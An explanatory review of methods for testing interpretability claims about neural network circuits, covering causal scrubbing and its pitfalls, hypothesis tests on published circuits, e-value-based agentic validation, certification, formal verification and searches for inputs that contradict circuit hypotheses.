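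The scores also did not distinguish well between hypotheses. To check that head 0.0 was doing something, the researchers replaced its output with its output on a random string. If claim 2 is right, this should remove the information that heads 1.0 and 2.0 need, but the score fell only from 88% to 84%.

A small error in claim 1 was almost as hard to see. In the first version of the claim, heads 1.0 and 2.0 only compared the number of opening and closing brackets, and this recovered 88%. Adding the check on the first bracket raised the score to 93%. The researchers already knew about this check from looking at the heads' outputs, and they noted that they could not have known from the 88% alone that anything was missing.

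### Results on induction

In *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, the researchers used the method to improve a hypothesis step by step, starting from the simple account that recovered 35%. They first let information through from all the heads in layer 0, but with attention weights taken from another text, which raised the score to 62%. Letting the induction heads compare the last three tokens instead of one raised it to 76%, which suggests that they look for longer repeated patterns, such as "X A" followed by "B".

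The researchers arrived at the 86% version, which treats three layer-0 heads as attending only to the current token, by examining the errors that borrowed attention weights caused. Those heads mostly attend to earlier copies of the current token, so weights from another text make them attend to the wrong positions. *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* adds another refinement for contexts where the previous-token head behaves differently, such as after "a" or certain quotation marks. This brought the score to 89%, although the researchers said their rule was clearly somewhat wrong.

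The 86% here isn't comparable to the 72% on brackets, because 0% for induction is the loss with only the induction heads resampled, so a hypothesis gets no credit for what the rest of the model does. The experiments used free swaps almost only. Each text had one partner text that supplied all its replacements, and the graph I was G with the unimportant arrows removed. We therefore learn a good deal from the results about which routes carry information to the induction heads, but less about what the information means.

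### A false hypothesis that passes perfectly

The hypothesis about the toy model is false because it leaves out C's flip. We measure the model's behaviour as its share of correct answers, where the correct answer is True if the first or second digit exceeds 3. The original model is right on 990 of the 1,000 inputs.

In a scrubbed run, the matched swaps for A and B always preserve the correct answer, so the only source of error is C. The hypothesis treats C as unimportant, so its activation comes from a random input. There are 10 inputs with three equal digits, so C flips the answer in 1% of runs, and the scrubbed model is also right 99% of the time. The formula for loss recovered, applied to accuracy, gives exactly 100%. With shuffled answers, the model would be right on about 73% of inputs, so

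(99 − 73) / (99 − 73) = 100%

The errors have moved, however. The original model is always wrong on (5, 5, 5), and the scrubbed model is right on it 99% of the time. On (5, 2, 7) the original is always right and the scrubbed model is wrong 1% of the time. Comparing the two models input by input gives an average difference of

(10 × 99% + 990 × 1%) / 1,000 = 1.98%

This is small because the flip is rare, but it isn't zero, and the ten inputs responsible are easy to identify. A searcher could also choose its swaps instead of drawing them at random. If it took C's activation from (5, 5, 5) every time, the model would be wrong on every input.

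The same thing happens in *practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing*, which tested the method on small hand-built programs. One program should report whether exactly one of two bits is 1, but it returns the first bit, which is right half the time. The false hypothesis that it returns the second bit recovers 100%, because the scrubbed program is also right half the time. Another program adds up a list of numbers whose last entry is either 1 or −1, then wrongly adds 2. The false hypothesis that it ignores the last entry also recovers 100%. When scrubbing replaces that entry, the error is 0 in a quarter of cases, 4 in another quarter and 2 in the rest, so the average stays at 2.

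*Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* recommends looking at the loss on individual inputs and being careful with models that perform badly, since their many errors leave more room for gains to cancel losses. It also found that the method works well on some problems. In a test of 24 hypotheses about the order in which a program adds four digits, the correct hypothesis had a loss of about zero, and hypotheses with more wrong steps had higher losses.

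Buck Shlegeris, a co-author of causal scrubbing, defended comparing averages in a comment on *practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing*. He explained that a researcher may only want to know why a model does well on average, in order to predict whether it will also do well on new data. If random noise inside the model changes individual answers, an input-by-input comparison penalises every explanation that doesn't reproduce the noise. But an average can't distinguish noise from a mechanism like C that acts on particular inputs. Another commenter suggested averaging the absolute difference in loss on each input, and mentioned that the choice of measure was controversial even among the method's developers. For someone looking for counterexamples, comparing input by input is clearly better, because the counterexample is an input.

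### Other false hypotheses that pass

*Causal Scrubbing* presents several ways to fool its own method. It describes two of them as cases where the hypothesis is not specific enough, and leaving something out makes the scrubbed model look better.

Causal scrubbing can miss two omissions from a hypothesis if their effects cancel. For example, the IOI circuit has "negative name-mover heads", which lower the probability of the correct name. Suppose the name-mover heads add 5 points to the correct name's score, some unnoticed heads add 1, and the negative heads subtract 1, for a total of 5. If a hypothesis mentions only the name-mover heads, causal scrubbing can resample everything else. If the resampled activations have no effect on average, the total is still 5, so the researcher has no reason to look for the other heads.

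Sampling activations independently can also hide noise. Neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, so that one concept interferes with the calculation for another. Suppose this interference has variance σ², and half of it reaches the output by each of two routes. In the real model the halves rise and fall together. If scrubbing takes them from two unrelated inputs, they partly cancel, and the variance becomes

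(σ/2)² + (σ/2)² = σ²/2

With a squared-error loss, the noise now adds half as much to the loss as it does in the real model. This reduction can offset the increase in loss from leaving a useful part of the model out of the hypothesis.

Causal scrubbing also can't distinguish between features that always occur together in the dataset. If the toy dataset contained only inputs whose second and third digits are equal, the hypothesis that B checks the third digit would permit the same matched swaps as the true hypothesis. When two features are highly but not perfectly correlated, the penalty for confusing them is small, as it was with the two versions of the check on brackets.

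Sometimes the dataset has too few matching inputs to test a hypothesis. Suppose a hypothesis says that a model's answer depends on a certain first name being the 12th, 45th and 317th token and a certain surname being the 13th, 46th and 234th. A collection of web text probably contains only one such passage. The swap then replaces the passage's activations with themselves, so nothing changes and the hypothesis passes untested. Features that vary continuously have a similar problem, because the method requires the two inputs to have exactly the same value and few pairs do. Redwood Research notes that the difficulty goes away if there is a way to produce inputs with the required property. A language model can write such inputs for many properties, so an AI agent could extend the method directly here.

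In one guessing game, the hypothesis supplies an answer that the model doesn't have. The model is given a number and asked for the last bit of its hash, a scrambled value that looks random to anyone who doesn't calculate it. In an EASY round, a correct guess scores 2 points and a wrong one loses 1. In a HARD round, a correct guess scores 10 and a wrong one loses 20. Saying "I don't know" scores 0. A model that can't calculate hashes should guess in EASY rounds, for an average of 0.5 points, and say "I don't know" in HARD rounds. If half the rounds are HARD, it averages 0.25 points per round.

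Now suppose someone claims that the model outputs its guess in EASY rounds and the correct answer in HARD rounds. Scrubbing replaces each input with one that has the same output according to the claim. In a HARD round whose correct answer is 1, half of the replacements are other HARD rounds, where the model says "I don't know". The other half are EASY rounds in which it guessed 1. So in half of the HARD rounds the scrubbed model gives the correct answer, and it averages 5 points. It loses a little in EASY rounds, where the average falls to 0.25, but overall it scores

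(5 + 0.25) / 2 = 2.625

This is more than ten times the real model's score. The choice of replacements leaked the correct answer, because the method used the hypothesis to decide which inputs were interchangeable. A score this far above the original would make anyone suspicious, but in a large hypothesis a smaller gain of the same kind could offset a real error elsewhere.

The authors doubted that any efficient check could reject every false explanation. They suggested letting an adversary add details to a hypothesis to see whether its score changes, but they hadn't worked out how to do this in general.

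### What the authors made of it later

In the earlier of his two assessments in the comments on Redwood Research's post, written a few months after publication, Shlegeris said his biggest regret was having thought he knew how to interpret the percentages. He would have been sympathetic to calling an explanation basically correct if it scored 95%, but the explanations Redwood tested had scored much lower. He thought it plausible that they were good enough to be useful for AI safety, but also that they were too incomplete to be worth anything. He wanted to judge explanations by whether people could do something with them, such as construct inputs on which the model fails.

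In his later review, he was more critical of interpretability than of causal scrubbing. He still considered the measure the most reasonable one by a large margin, and said that a simpler procedure couldn't give a single number for a whole explanation, because that requires making all the swaps at once. But he saw the main contribution as a negative result. He said that induction heads had turned out to be more complicated than many people had claimed, and that the results on the IOI circuit were mediocre. He doubted that anyone had produced, or would produce, a very faithful explanation of a model that wasn't a toy. Redwood stopped working on interpretability a few months after the research, and he was glad.

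He also thought few others adopted the method because it is moderately annoying to implement and makes explanations look bad, which gives researchers little incentive to use it, and because the field wasn't very focused on checking whether its explanations are faithful.

Others in the thread agreed only in part. One researcher replied that the method had been useful on small models. They had written their own version and found that a published explanation of how a small network does modular arithmetic held up quite well, and two other researchers had used similar tests to confirm their solutions to a set of interpretability puzzles. But the first researcher agreed that the consistently poor scores were part of the reason few people had adopted the method. An earlier commenter had worried that its standard for what counts as a circuit was too strict.

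Thomas Kwa asked whether Shlegeris's pessimism extended to circuits without labels, where researchers identify which parts of a model do a task but not what each part means. Someone replied that Shlegeris probably meant explanations that people can fully understand, and that the prospects for unlabelled circuits would depend on the architecture and on how small the circuit had to be. If Shlegeris is right, an AI searcher will refute nearly every detailed hypothesis about a large model, and the useful findings will be how large the failures are and where they occur. Less informative claims, about only which parts matter, may last longer.

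In the comments on *practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing*, Shlegeris said he regretted presenting the method as a test of hypotheses. He now preferred to say that it works out one strong prediction of a hypothesis, that making all the permitted swaps at once won't change the average behaviour. The hypothesis has a problem if this prediction is wrong, but it may still fail on a different selection of swaps even if the prediction is right. He pointed out that a researcher could just as well choose the permitted selection that makes the hypothesis look worst.

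## Statistical tests of circuit claims

Causal scrubbing scores a hypothesis as a percentage but doesn't indicate how high the percentage should be. Calculating how likely a score would be if some simple claim about the circuit were true can make the score easier to interpret. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) did this for six circuits that other researchers had published.

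The tests follow the standard procedure for testing hypotheses. The researcher chooses a null hypothesis, which is a claim they treat as true unless the data would be very surprising under it. The p-value is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those observed if the null is true. If the p-value is below a level α chosen in advance, usually 5%, the researcher rejects the null. This limits how often they reject a true null, but not how often they fail to reject a false one, so the choice of null can decide whether a circuit passes.

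### Five tests

Shi and colleagues run a circuit alone by replacing the values carried by the model's other connections with either zeros or activations from a similar prompt with different key words. A score s measures how well the model or the circuit does on each prompt. For IOI, s is how strongly the output favours "Mary" over "John".

"Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs" (Shi et al., 2024) sets three criteria for a circuit and gives a strict test for each. The circuit should preserve the model's behaviour, contain everything that the behaviour depends on, and have no unnecessary connections.

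**Equivalence.** If the circuit does the task as well as the full model, each should score higher than the other about half the time. With Δ as the circuit's score minus the model's on the same prompt, the null is

|P(Δ > 0) − 1/2| < ε

where ε is the tolerance, which they set to 0.1. The statistic is the distance between 1/2 and the share of prompts on which the circuit wins. This is a fairly odd definition of equivalence. A circuit that beats the model by a mile on half the prompts and loses by a mile on the rest would pass, while a perfect copy of the model never wins, so by the formula it would fail.

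**Independence.** If the circuit alone performs the task, the rest of the model should be unable to perform it. The null hypothesis is that the scores of the model without the circuit are statistically independent of the full model's scores. The test statistic, HSIC, measures any kind of dependence between the two sets of scores. Shi and colleagues shuffle the model's scores among the prompts many times, and the p-value is the share of shuffles that show more dependence than the real pairing.

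The minimality test measures how much removing each connection changes the circuit's score. For comparison, it adds a random path, assumed to be useless, to the circuit and measures the effect of removing one of the new connections. The null hypothesis is that removing the circuit's own connection changes the score more than at least 90% of these random removals do. If the test rejects this for any connection, the circuit isn't minimal. To correct for testing many connections, it divides the significance level α by the number of tests.

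The other two tests are looser and compare the circuit with random circuits. The sufficiency test checks whether the circuit reproduces the model's scores better than 90% of random circuits do. The partial necessity test checks whether removing the circuit does more damage than removing a random one, at least 90% of the time. With 100 random circuits, the circuit has to beat at least 96 of them for the p-value to fall below 5%.

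| Test | Null hypothesis | Result of too little data |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | The circuit and the model are about equally likely to win | The circuit passes |
| Independence | Without the circuit, the model's scores are unrelated to its normal scores | The circuit passes |
| Minimality | Every connection matters more than 90% of random extra ones | The circuit passes |
| Sufficiency | The circuit beats fewer than 90% of random circuits | The circuit fails |
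| Partial necessity | Removing the circuit is worse than removing a random one at most 90% of the time | The circuit fails |

It's easy to mix up whether rejecting the null counts for or against a circuit. In Shi and colleagues' paper, the caption of the main results table describes a tick as a rejected null, but in the text and appendix a tick means that the circuit passed. For the strict tests, passing means that the null was not rejected.

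### Results on six circuits

Two of the circuits are synthetic. They were made with Tracr, which compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer, so the true circuit is known. One reverses a sequence and the other calculates what proportion of the tokens are "x". Researchers found the other four in trained models. These are the induction and IOI circuits, a "greater-than" circuit in GPT-2 small, which completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a number above 73, and a "docstring" circuit in a four-layer model, which predicts the next variable name in the documentation of a Python function.

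| Circuit | Equivalence (share of prompts the circuit wins) | Independence (p-value) | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracr, reversal | Pass, by construction | Pass (1.000) | Pass |
| Tracr, proportion | Pass, by construction | Pass (1.000) | Pass |
| Induction | Fail (3%) | Pass (0.669) | Pass |
| IOI | Fail (24%) | Fail (0.01) | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail (7%) | Fail (0.000) | Fail |
| Docstring | Fail (10%) | Fail (0.01) | Unclear |

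The synthetic circuits meet the criteria, and the discovered ones meet them to varying degrees. Shi and colleagues take the synthetic results as support for the tests themselves, though they couldn't run the equivalence test on the synthetic circuits because circuit and model always get the same score. The paper is inconsistent about whether the docstring circuit passes the minimality test. According to the main text it does, but according to the appendix only the induction and Tracr circuits pass, and fewer than half of the docstring circuit's connections can be distinguished from the random ones.

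They also removed connections one after another, starting with the least important. The greater-than circuit was just as faithful after losing about half of its connections, and the IOI circuit could lose about 20% with little effect.

All four discovered circuits did much better than chance. The IOI and greater-than circuits reproduced the model's scores significantly better than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections, and the induction and docstring circuits did significantly better than random circuits containing 30%. Removing any of the four did more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size from the rest of the model. The docstring circuit failed this test when the random circuits could come from anywhere in the model.

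For IOI and greater-than, replacing the whole model's activations with those from an altered prompt did less damage than replacing only the circuit's. This didn't happen when the researchers replaced activations with zeros. They concluded that the damage from removing a circuit isn't enough to judge the circuit.

### Passing by default

Suppose a circuit beats the model on 24% of prompts, as the IOI circuit did, and ε is 0.1. If the researcher tries only 10 prompts, the equivalence test rejects equivalence only when the circuit beats the model on at most 1 or at least 9 of them. This happens about 27% of the time, so this poor circuit passes about 73% of the time. The researcher could then truthfully report finding no significant difference between the circuit and the model, but the result would be nearly worthless as evidence that the two perform equally well.

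The alternative is to make the null hypothesis that the circuit and the model differ. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) does this to test whether a compressed language model is as good as the original, using TOST (two one-sided tests). In our example, the researcher would have to reject both "the circuit wins at most 40% of prompts" and "the circuit wins at least 60%", each at the 5% level. The table shows how often a poor circuit, which wins 24% of prompts, and a good circuit, which wins exactly half, pass under each null.

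| Prompts | Null "they match": poor circuit passes | Null "they match": good circuit passes | Null "they differ": poor circuit passes | Null "they differ": good circuit passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 73% | 98% | 0% | 0% |
| 100 | 4% | 100% | 0% | 24% |
| 1,000 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

The choice of null hypothesis makes no difference here with 1,000 prompts, but it determines the result with 10. If the null is that the circuit and the full model differ, a claim cannot pass without enough data, so the person making the claim bears the burden of a weak test.

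The independence test can also miss a real dependence when it has little data. This may have helped the induction circuit, which passed on data from only 40 passages. Its measured dependence was 0.001, the same to three decimals as for IOI and docstring, which both failed, though the values aren't strictly comparable between tasks. With enough data, the test would reject a circuit for even a trivial dependence, because it has no tolerance. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a real difference.

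### POPPER and e-values

All of these tests are fixed in advance, but an AI agent would choose each test after seeing the result of the last one. POPPER, the system that Fa and Culjak cite, allows this (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025, *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*). One agent designs a test of something the hypothesis implies, and a second agent writes the code, runs the test and reports a p-value. The agents repeat this until the evidence is strong enough or the budget runs out.

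POPPER combines the results using e-values. An e-value is a number that is never negative and whose average is at most 1 if the null is true:

E[e] ≤ 1

An e-value can be thought of as the payout from a $1 bet against the null. If the null is true, the bet doesn't make money on average, so a large payout is evidence that the null is false. *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) explains e-values using Markov's inequality, which implies that if the null is true, the probability of a payout of 1/α or more is at most α. A researcher who rejects the null when the e-value reaches 10 will therefore reject a true null at most 10% of the time.

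POPPER turns each p-value into an e-value with the formula

e = κ × p^(κ−1), for some κ between 0 and 1

and multiplies the e-values together. The product is like reinvesting the whole payout in the next bet. If each bet is fair given everything that came before, so is the whole series, and the gambler can stop whenever they like. This is why an agent can look at the evidence so far and decide whether to continue, which would invalidate an ordinary p-value.

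The hypothesis in Huang and colleagues' example is that the gene ZAP70 regulates production of interleukin-2, an immune system protein. The numbers in the example match κ = 1/2, which gives e = 1/(2√p), so a p-value above 0.25 reduces the total.

1. The first test gives p = 1.0, so e = 0.5.
2. The second gives p = 0.0088, so e is about 5.3 and the total is 2.67.
3. The third test fails to run.
4. The fourth gives p = 0.00047, so e is about 23. The reported total is 30.78.

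The total of 30.78 is about half of 2.67 × 23, so the failed test apparently counted as another factor of 0.5. POPPER accepts the hypothesis because the total is above 10.

Despite its name, POPPER looks for evidence in favor of a hypothesis, whereas a search for counterexamples looks for evidence against it. To test whether ZAP70 regulates interleukin-2, POPPER's agents try to refute the null that it does *not*, and a large e-value supports the hypothesis. If the agents do a bad job, the total e-value stays low and the hypothesis remains unvalidated, which isn't the same as refuted. In a search for counterexamples, poor work by the agents makes the hypothesis look good.

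The guarantee depends on three assumptions. First, the agents must choose each test without having seen the data it will use, so POPPER shows the agent that designs the tests only the names and descriptions of the columns. Second, the decision to stop testing may depend only on the data so far. Third, if the null hypothesis is true, the null of every individual test must be true as well. To make this last assumption more plausible, a separate language model screens out tests that seem irrelevant to the hypothesis.

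Huang and colleagues measured false positives by shuffling the columns of their datasets, which removed the relationships in the data. With α at 10%, POPPER accepted between 8.2% and 10.3% of the false hypotheses on three benchmarks, and between 58% and 64% of the true ones. Without the relevance check, the false positive rate rose to 34% on one benchmark. The rate also depends heavily on the language model, since POPPER accepted 78% of the false hypotheses on that benchmark with Claude Haiku 3.5 and 3% with o1. The test's reliability therefore depends on the quality of the agents' p-values and of their judgement about what a hypothesis implies.

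That judgement is a bigger problem for mechanistic hypotheses. For example, the false hypothesis about the toy model leaves out C's flip. An agent might test whether the model answers True more often when the first digit exceeds 3. It does, and the e-value would be very large, but this only refutes the claim that the first digit has no effect. The test can't distinguish the false hypothesis from the correct one, because both predict this result. For "gene X affects Y", the natural null is that there is no relationship. A mechanistic hypothesis can be wrong in many ways that leave most of its implications true, so its null has to include those cases.

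### Fixed tests and adaptive search

A fixed test lets a researcher control how often they wrongly reject the null hypothesis on a sample planned in advance, but they learn little about rare inputs outside that sample. An agent searching adaptively can go straight to those inputs, but the error rate no longer holds if it treats each attempt as a separate test. If the null hypothesis is true and the agent tests 20 independent groups of prompts at the 5% level, it has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of at least one false alarm. Adaptive search causes little trouble for a claim about every input, but it does for a claim about an average, because the inputs an agent picks aren't a representative sample.

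*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) tests claims about a circuit's average score over a distribution of inputs and a distribution of interventions, both stated in advance. To certify a circuit, the researcher has to show that its fidelity exceeds a stated threshold, so a circuit tested on too little data is not certified. The method uses confidence sequences, which are intervals that stay valid however often the researcher looks at the results. These intervals are wider than those for a sample size fixed in advance. After 1,000 tests, the simplest version gives a margin of ±9.5 percentage points at 95% confidence, compared with ±4.3 for a fixed sample size. In Asiaee's experiments, a version built on the same betting idea as e-values needed 10 to 30 times fewer tests for certification.

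The method also lets the sampler chase failures, as long as it corrects for doing so. In the toy model, replacing C's activation with one from a random input flips the answer on (5, 2, 7) 1% of the time. Suppose the searcher notices where the flips come from and takes half its replacements from the 10 inputs with three equal digits, while drawing the other half at random. It sees a failure in 50.5% of its tests. Each test is then weighted by how likely it was under the original distribution, divided by how likely the searcher was to choose it. This gives each failure a weight of 0.01/0.505, or about 0.02, and the estimate is

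50.5% × 0.0198 = 1%

The searcher gets plenty of counterexamples to study, and the researcher still gets a valid estimate of how common they are, but only if the searcher can state the probability of choosing each possible test. This is easy for a program that picks tests from a list but hard for an AI agent that writes new sentences.

Asiaee certified some claims of high fidelity for an IOI circuit and found that some apparent differences between methods weren't statistically supported. The results depended on the distribution of interventions, so a certificate for swaps that give each variable a 10% chance of replacement doesn't carry over to swaps that replace half of the variables. A certificate also covers only average fidelity. The false hypothesis about the toy model could earn one for 95% fidelity, because the scrubbed model differs from the original only about 2% of the time.

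### Stability and proof

*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz et al., 2026) guarantees that a circuit won't change if someone edits the dataset used to find it. The method deletes examples at random, reruns the search many times, and keeps only the parts on which the runs nearly always agree. For example, if each run drops 90% of the examples and a part has to appear in more than 95% of runs, the paper's formula guarantees that adding, removing or replacing any five examples won't change whether that part is included. The resulting circuits were smaller and often more accurate. But a stable circuit can be wrong, since a search method with a consistent bias would find the same wrong circuit every time.

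The tests of Shi and colleagues take one experimental setup as given, so it is still worth checking whether a circuit claim holds under other reasonable setups. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) compared circuits from different but defensible analyses of the same behaviour. Even when the circuits were the same size, 27% of pairs of analyses disagreed about which band of layers was mainly responsible. Random circuits of that size disagreed 38% of the time, so the analyses did find something, but the claim about where the behaviour happens often depended on the researcher's choices.

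The method might also find a circuit where none exists. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after a brain-imaging study in which standard software found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon, proposes running each interpretability method on a copy of the network with random weights. It describes the tests of Shi and colleagues as the closest existing version of this, but those tests compare a circuit with random circuits inside the same trained model. This shows that the choice of connections matters, but not that the method would find no circuit in an untrained network.

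The strongest guarantee is a proof. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026, *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*) place a copy of the circuit beside the full network, feed both the same input, and use a neural network verifier to prove that their outputs can't differ by more than a tolerance δ anywhere in a region around each chosen input. The proof covers all of the infinitely many inputs in the region, so it rules out any counterexample there. They used small image-recognition networks and compared their circuits with ones that had met the same tolerance only on sampled inputs.

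| Dataset | Sampled circuits that held across the whole region | Proven circuits | Time per circuit, sampled | Time per circuit, proven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 46.5% | 100% | 0.23 s | 2,971 s |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 19.2% | 100% | 0.31 s | 612 s |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 27.6% | 100% | 0.11 s | 991 s |
| TaxiNet (aircraft taxiing) | 9.5% | 100% | 0.01 s | 180 s |

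The proven circuits were only slightly larger, at 19 filters instead of 16 on CIFAR-10. On these networks, most circuits that passed on sampled inputs had counterexamples near those inputs. The proofs cover only the neighbourhoods of the chosen inputs. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verifiers can't yet handle state-of-the-art models.

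## Searching for inputs that contradict the hypothesis

When a model is too large for a verifier, the searcher has to run inputs through it and look at the results. The crudest method samples inputs at random from the hypothesis's scope. The most directed method uses a language model to write new texts based on the results from earlier ones.

### Random sampling

A random sampler draws inputs from the hypothesis's scope, runs the model on each, and compares the result with what the hypothesis predicts. Repeating this with a different random seed should give about the same failure rate, which is also an estimate for the whole scope. More directed methods don't provide such an estimate because they favor inputs that are likely to contradict the hypothesis.

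The drawback is that rare failures are easy to miss. If a fraction q of the inputs contradicts the hypothesis, n independent draws miss all of them with probability

(1 − q)ⁿ

If the IOI circuit failed on one prompt in 10,000, a sample of 1,000 prompts would contain no failures about 90% of the time. Sampling from an IOI template also can't reveal failures on sentences that the template doesn't allow.

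### Ranking inputs by disagreement

Researchers can get more out of the same sample by sorting it instead of averaging it. In their study of the IOI, docstring and greater-than circuits, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso took 1,000 ordinary ("clean") prompts and 1,000 altered ("corrupted") ones for each task and combined them into a million pairs. For each pair they ran the circuit on the clean prompt and resampled everything outside it from the corrupted one. They then measured how far the circuit's output was from the full model's, using the KL divergence:

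KL = Σ M(t) × ln( M(t) / C(t) )

M(t) and C(t) are the probabilities that the model and the circuit give to token t, and the sum runs over all tokens. The divergence is zero if the two agree exactly. It becomes large when the circuit gives a low probability to a token that the model gives a high probability. For example, if the model gives "Mary" a probability of 100% and the circuit gives it 1%, the divergence is ln(100), or about 4.6.

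| Circuit | Mean | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

The IOI circuit's average of 5.15 already shows that it does poorly on this test. The ranking is still useful because it gives the researcher specific failures to study. In the worst IOI pair, the clean prompt is "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to". The full model continues with "Tiffany" and the circuit with "them". In the corrupted prompt, a third person gives a drink to two others, so "them" would naturally finish that sentence. The circuit's answer therefore probably came from activations that weren't supposed to matter.

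Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso noticed that many of the worst prompts involved romantic objects. Six of the ten worst pairs have somebody giving a kiss or a necklace, although the dataset has eight objects. When they grouped all million pairs by object, kisses and necklaces again did especially badly in the highest percentiles. They speculate that some parts of the model outside the circuit are inactive in normal contexts but activate for romantic objects.

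This is an interesting guess, but the evidence for it is thin. The other four of the ten worst pairs are about basketballs, and all four pairs with "kiss" share the same clean prompt. Five of the ten pairs also share one corrupted prompt, which may be part of the problem. Other objects and places did badly too. The romantic explanation is a new mechanistic hypothesis, and someone could test it by changing only "kiss" to "bone" in the worst pairs and checking whether the divergence falls.

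The docstring failures are similarly concentrated. Seven of the ten worst pairs use the same corrupted prompt, a function with a parameter called "file", and the circuit often predicts "file" even though the clean prompt never mentions it. The researchers looked for a general pattern among the inputs where the circuit did badly but couldn't confirm one statistically.

The greater-than circuit was the most robust, and its most likely answer matched the model's in all ten of its worst pairs. The worst clean prompts contain a late year such as 1694, which leaves only five valid endings, while the corrupted prompts contain a year such as 1601, which leaves 98. If both outputs were spread evenly over the valid endings, the divergence would be ln(98/5), or about 3.0. The measured maximum is 5.31, so the difference in valid endings explains only part of the divergence. The same circuit failed all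 three of Shi and colleagues' strict tests, so the verdict depends heavily on the measure. A small but consistent shortfall is enough to fail their equivalence test.

### Should any two inputs go together?

The original work on these circuits used more restricted prompt pairs. In the IOI task, the corrupted prompt kept the place and the object and changed only the names. In the docstring task, it changed only the parameter names in the documentation, and in the greater-than task, it kept the event and the century. A defender of the circuits could say that uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, by mixing prompts freely, tested a broader claim than anyone had made.

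They give three reasons for mixing freely: nothing in Wang and colleagues' explanation of IOI depends on the place or the object, the model doesn't need the information that the swap removes, and the prompts still follow the same narrow template, so the test isn't very unusual. They reran the experiment with the original kind of pair anyway.

| Circuit | Mean, free pairs | Mean, matched pairs | Maximum, free pairs | Maximum, matched pairs |
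|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 | 0.59 | 14.64 | 8.83 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 1.38 | 12.07 | 9.97 |
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 0.08 | 5.31 | 0.60 |

With matched pairs, the average for IOI fell by almost 90%, but the maximum fell by only 40%. Judged by the average alone, the circuit would now look fairly good, but the worst case would still be about 15 standard deviations above the average.

The matched failures are also harder to explain away. In all ten of the worst matched IOI pairs that the paper lists, the circuit's top answer is the repeated name, which the circuit should be able to avoid. For example, given a sentence in which Stephen and Jacob have fun at a house and Jacob gives a necklace to someone, the model outputs "Stephen" and the circuit outputs "Jacob". If the circuit answers "them" instead, a defender can reply that the hypothesis was only about choosing between two names.

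Which pairs are fair depends on the hypothesis. Matched pairs are the right test if the claim is that nothing outside the circuit affects which of the two names the model gives the higher probability. Free mixing, which is also how Redwood Research's free swaps work, is fair if the claim is that nothing outside the circuit affects the next token. Wang and colleagues explain how the model picks a name but say less about how it predicts that a name comes next, and free mixing may disturb that as well. The person stating the hypothesis should specify in its scope which of these claims they mean.

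Ranking finds only failures that are already in the dataset. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suspect that the IOI circuit would do worse on objects outside their list of eight, and ask what happens when Mary "has secret plans to give an atomic bomb". Their million pairs also contain only 1,000 different clean prompts, so the pairs can't be counted as a million independent tests in the sample-size formula they derive.

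### Inserting the words that might be responsible

A researcher who suspects a specific flaw in a hypothesis can construct inputs to test for it. Ma and colleagues did this for sparse autoencoder features that supposedly track reasoning. They define a genuine reasoning feature as one that activates much more on reasoning than on other text. It must also not activate on text that merely contains words common in reasoning, such as "therefore", and it must keep activating when someone rewrites the reasoning in a different style.

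They started from the features that earlier methods would have picked. For each feature, they recorded the highest activation in each of 1,000 passages of step-by-step reasoning and 1,000 passages of general web text, all 64 tokens long. They ranked the features by Cohen's d, the difference between the two averages divided by the pooled standard deviation, and kept up to 100. Their main experiments cover 14 configurations, pairing each of seven combinations of model and layer with two reasoning datasets, one of mathematics problems and one of general questions. Three more models add six configurations, and two reruns with other ranking methods add two, which appears to be how they reach 22.

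For the Gemma 3 models, only 11 to 32 of the 100 candidate features selected with one dataset were also selected with the other. A feature could narrowly miss one list and still respond to reasoning, but overlap this low suggests many candidates respond to something specific to how one dataset is written.

Ma and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to suspect individual words. They model the activation on a reasoning passage as

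h = a·v₁ + b·g

Here v₁ is the direction for a recurring cue, such as the word "wait", and a is its strength. The other term, of strength b, stands for everything that varies between different ways of writing the same reasoning, and g is random noise across k − 1 other directions. An autoencoder pays a penalty, λ, for using dictionary entries. In their simplified version, this shrinks each component of h by λ/2 and removes any component smaller than that. The cue is one large component, so most of it survives. The rest consists of many small components, which mostly fall below the cutoff. The expected squared size of what survives from the second term is at most

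b² × √(2/π) × e^(−u²/2) / u, where u = λ√(k − 1) / 2b

With a = b = 1 and λ = 0.5, the cue keeps three-quarters of its strength. The second term keeps at most 29% of its squared size if it has 25 directions and at most 1.4% if it has 100. An autoencoder would then have a feature for "wait" but no single feature for reasoning. Ma and colleagues present this only as motivation, since real training is more complicated.

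To test whether words explain the activations, they found the tokens that activated each feature most strongly and inserted them into ordinary web text in eight ways. In some, they put three tokens at the start, scattered them through the passage or replaced existing words with them. In others, they inserted pairs or triples of consecutive tokens, or kept some of the words that usually came before the token. For each feature, they compared 500 ordinary passages with 500 altered ones and kept the strongest of the eight effects.

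| Strongest effect of insertion | Required p-value | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| d of at least 0.8 | Below 0.01 | Token-driven |
| d from 0.5 to 0.8 | Below 0.01 | Partially token-driven |
| d from 0.2 to 0.5 | Below 0.05 | Weakly token-driven |
| d below 0.2, or p of 0.05 or more | None | Context-dependent |

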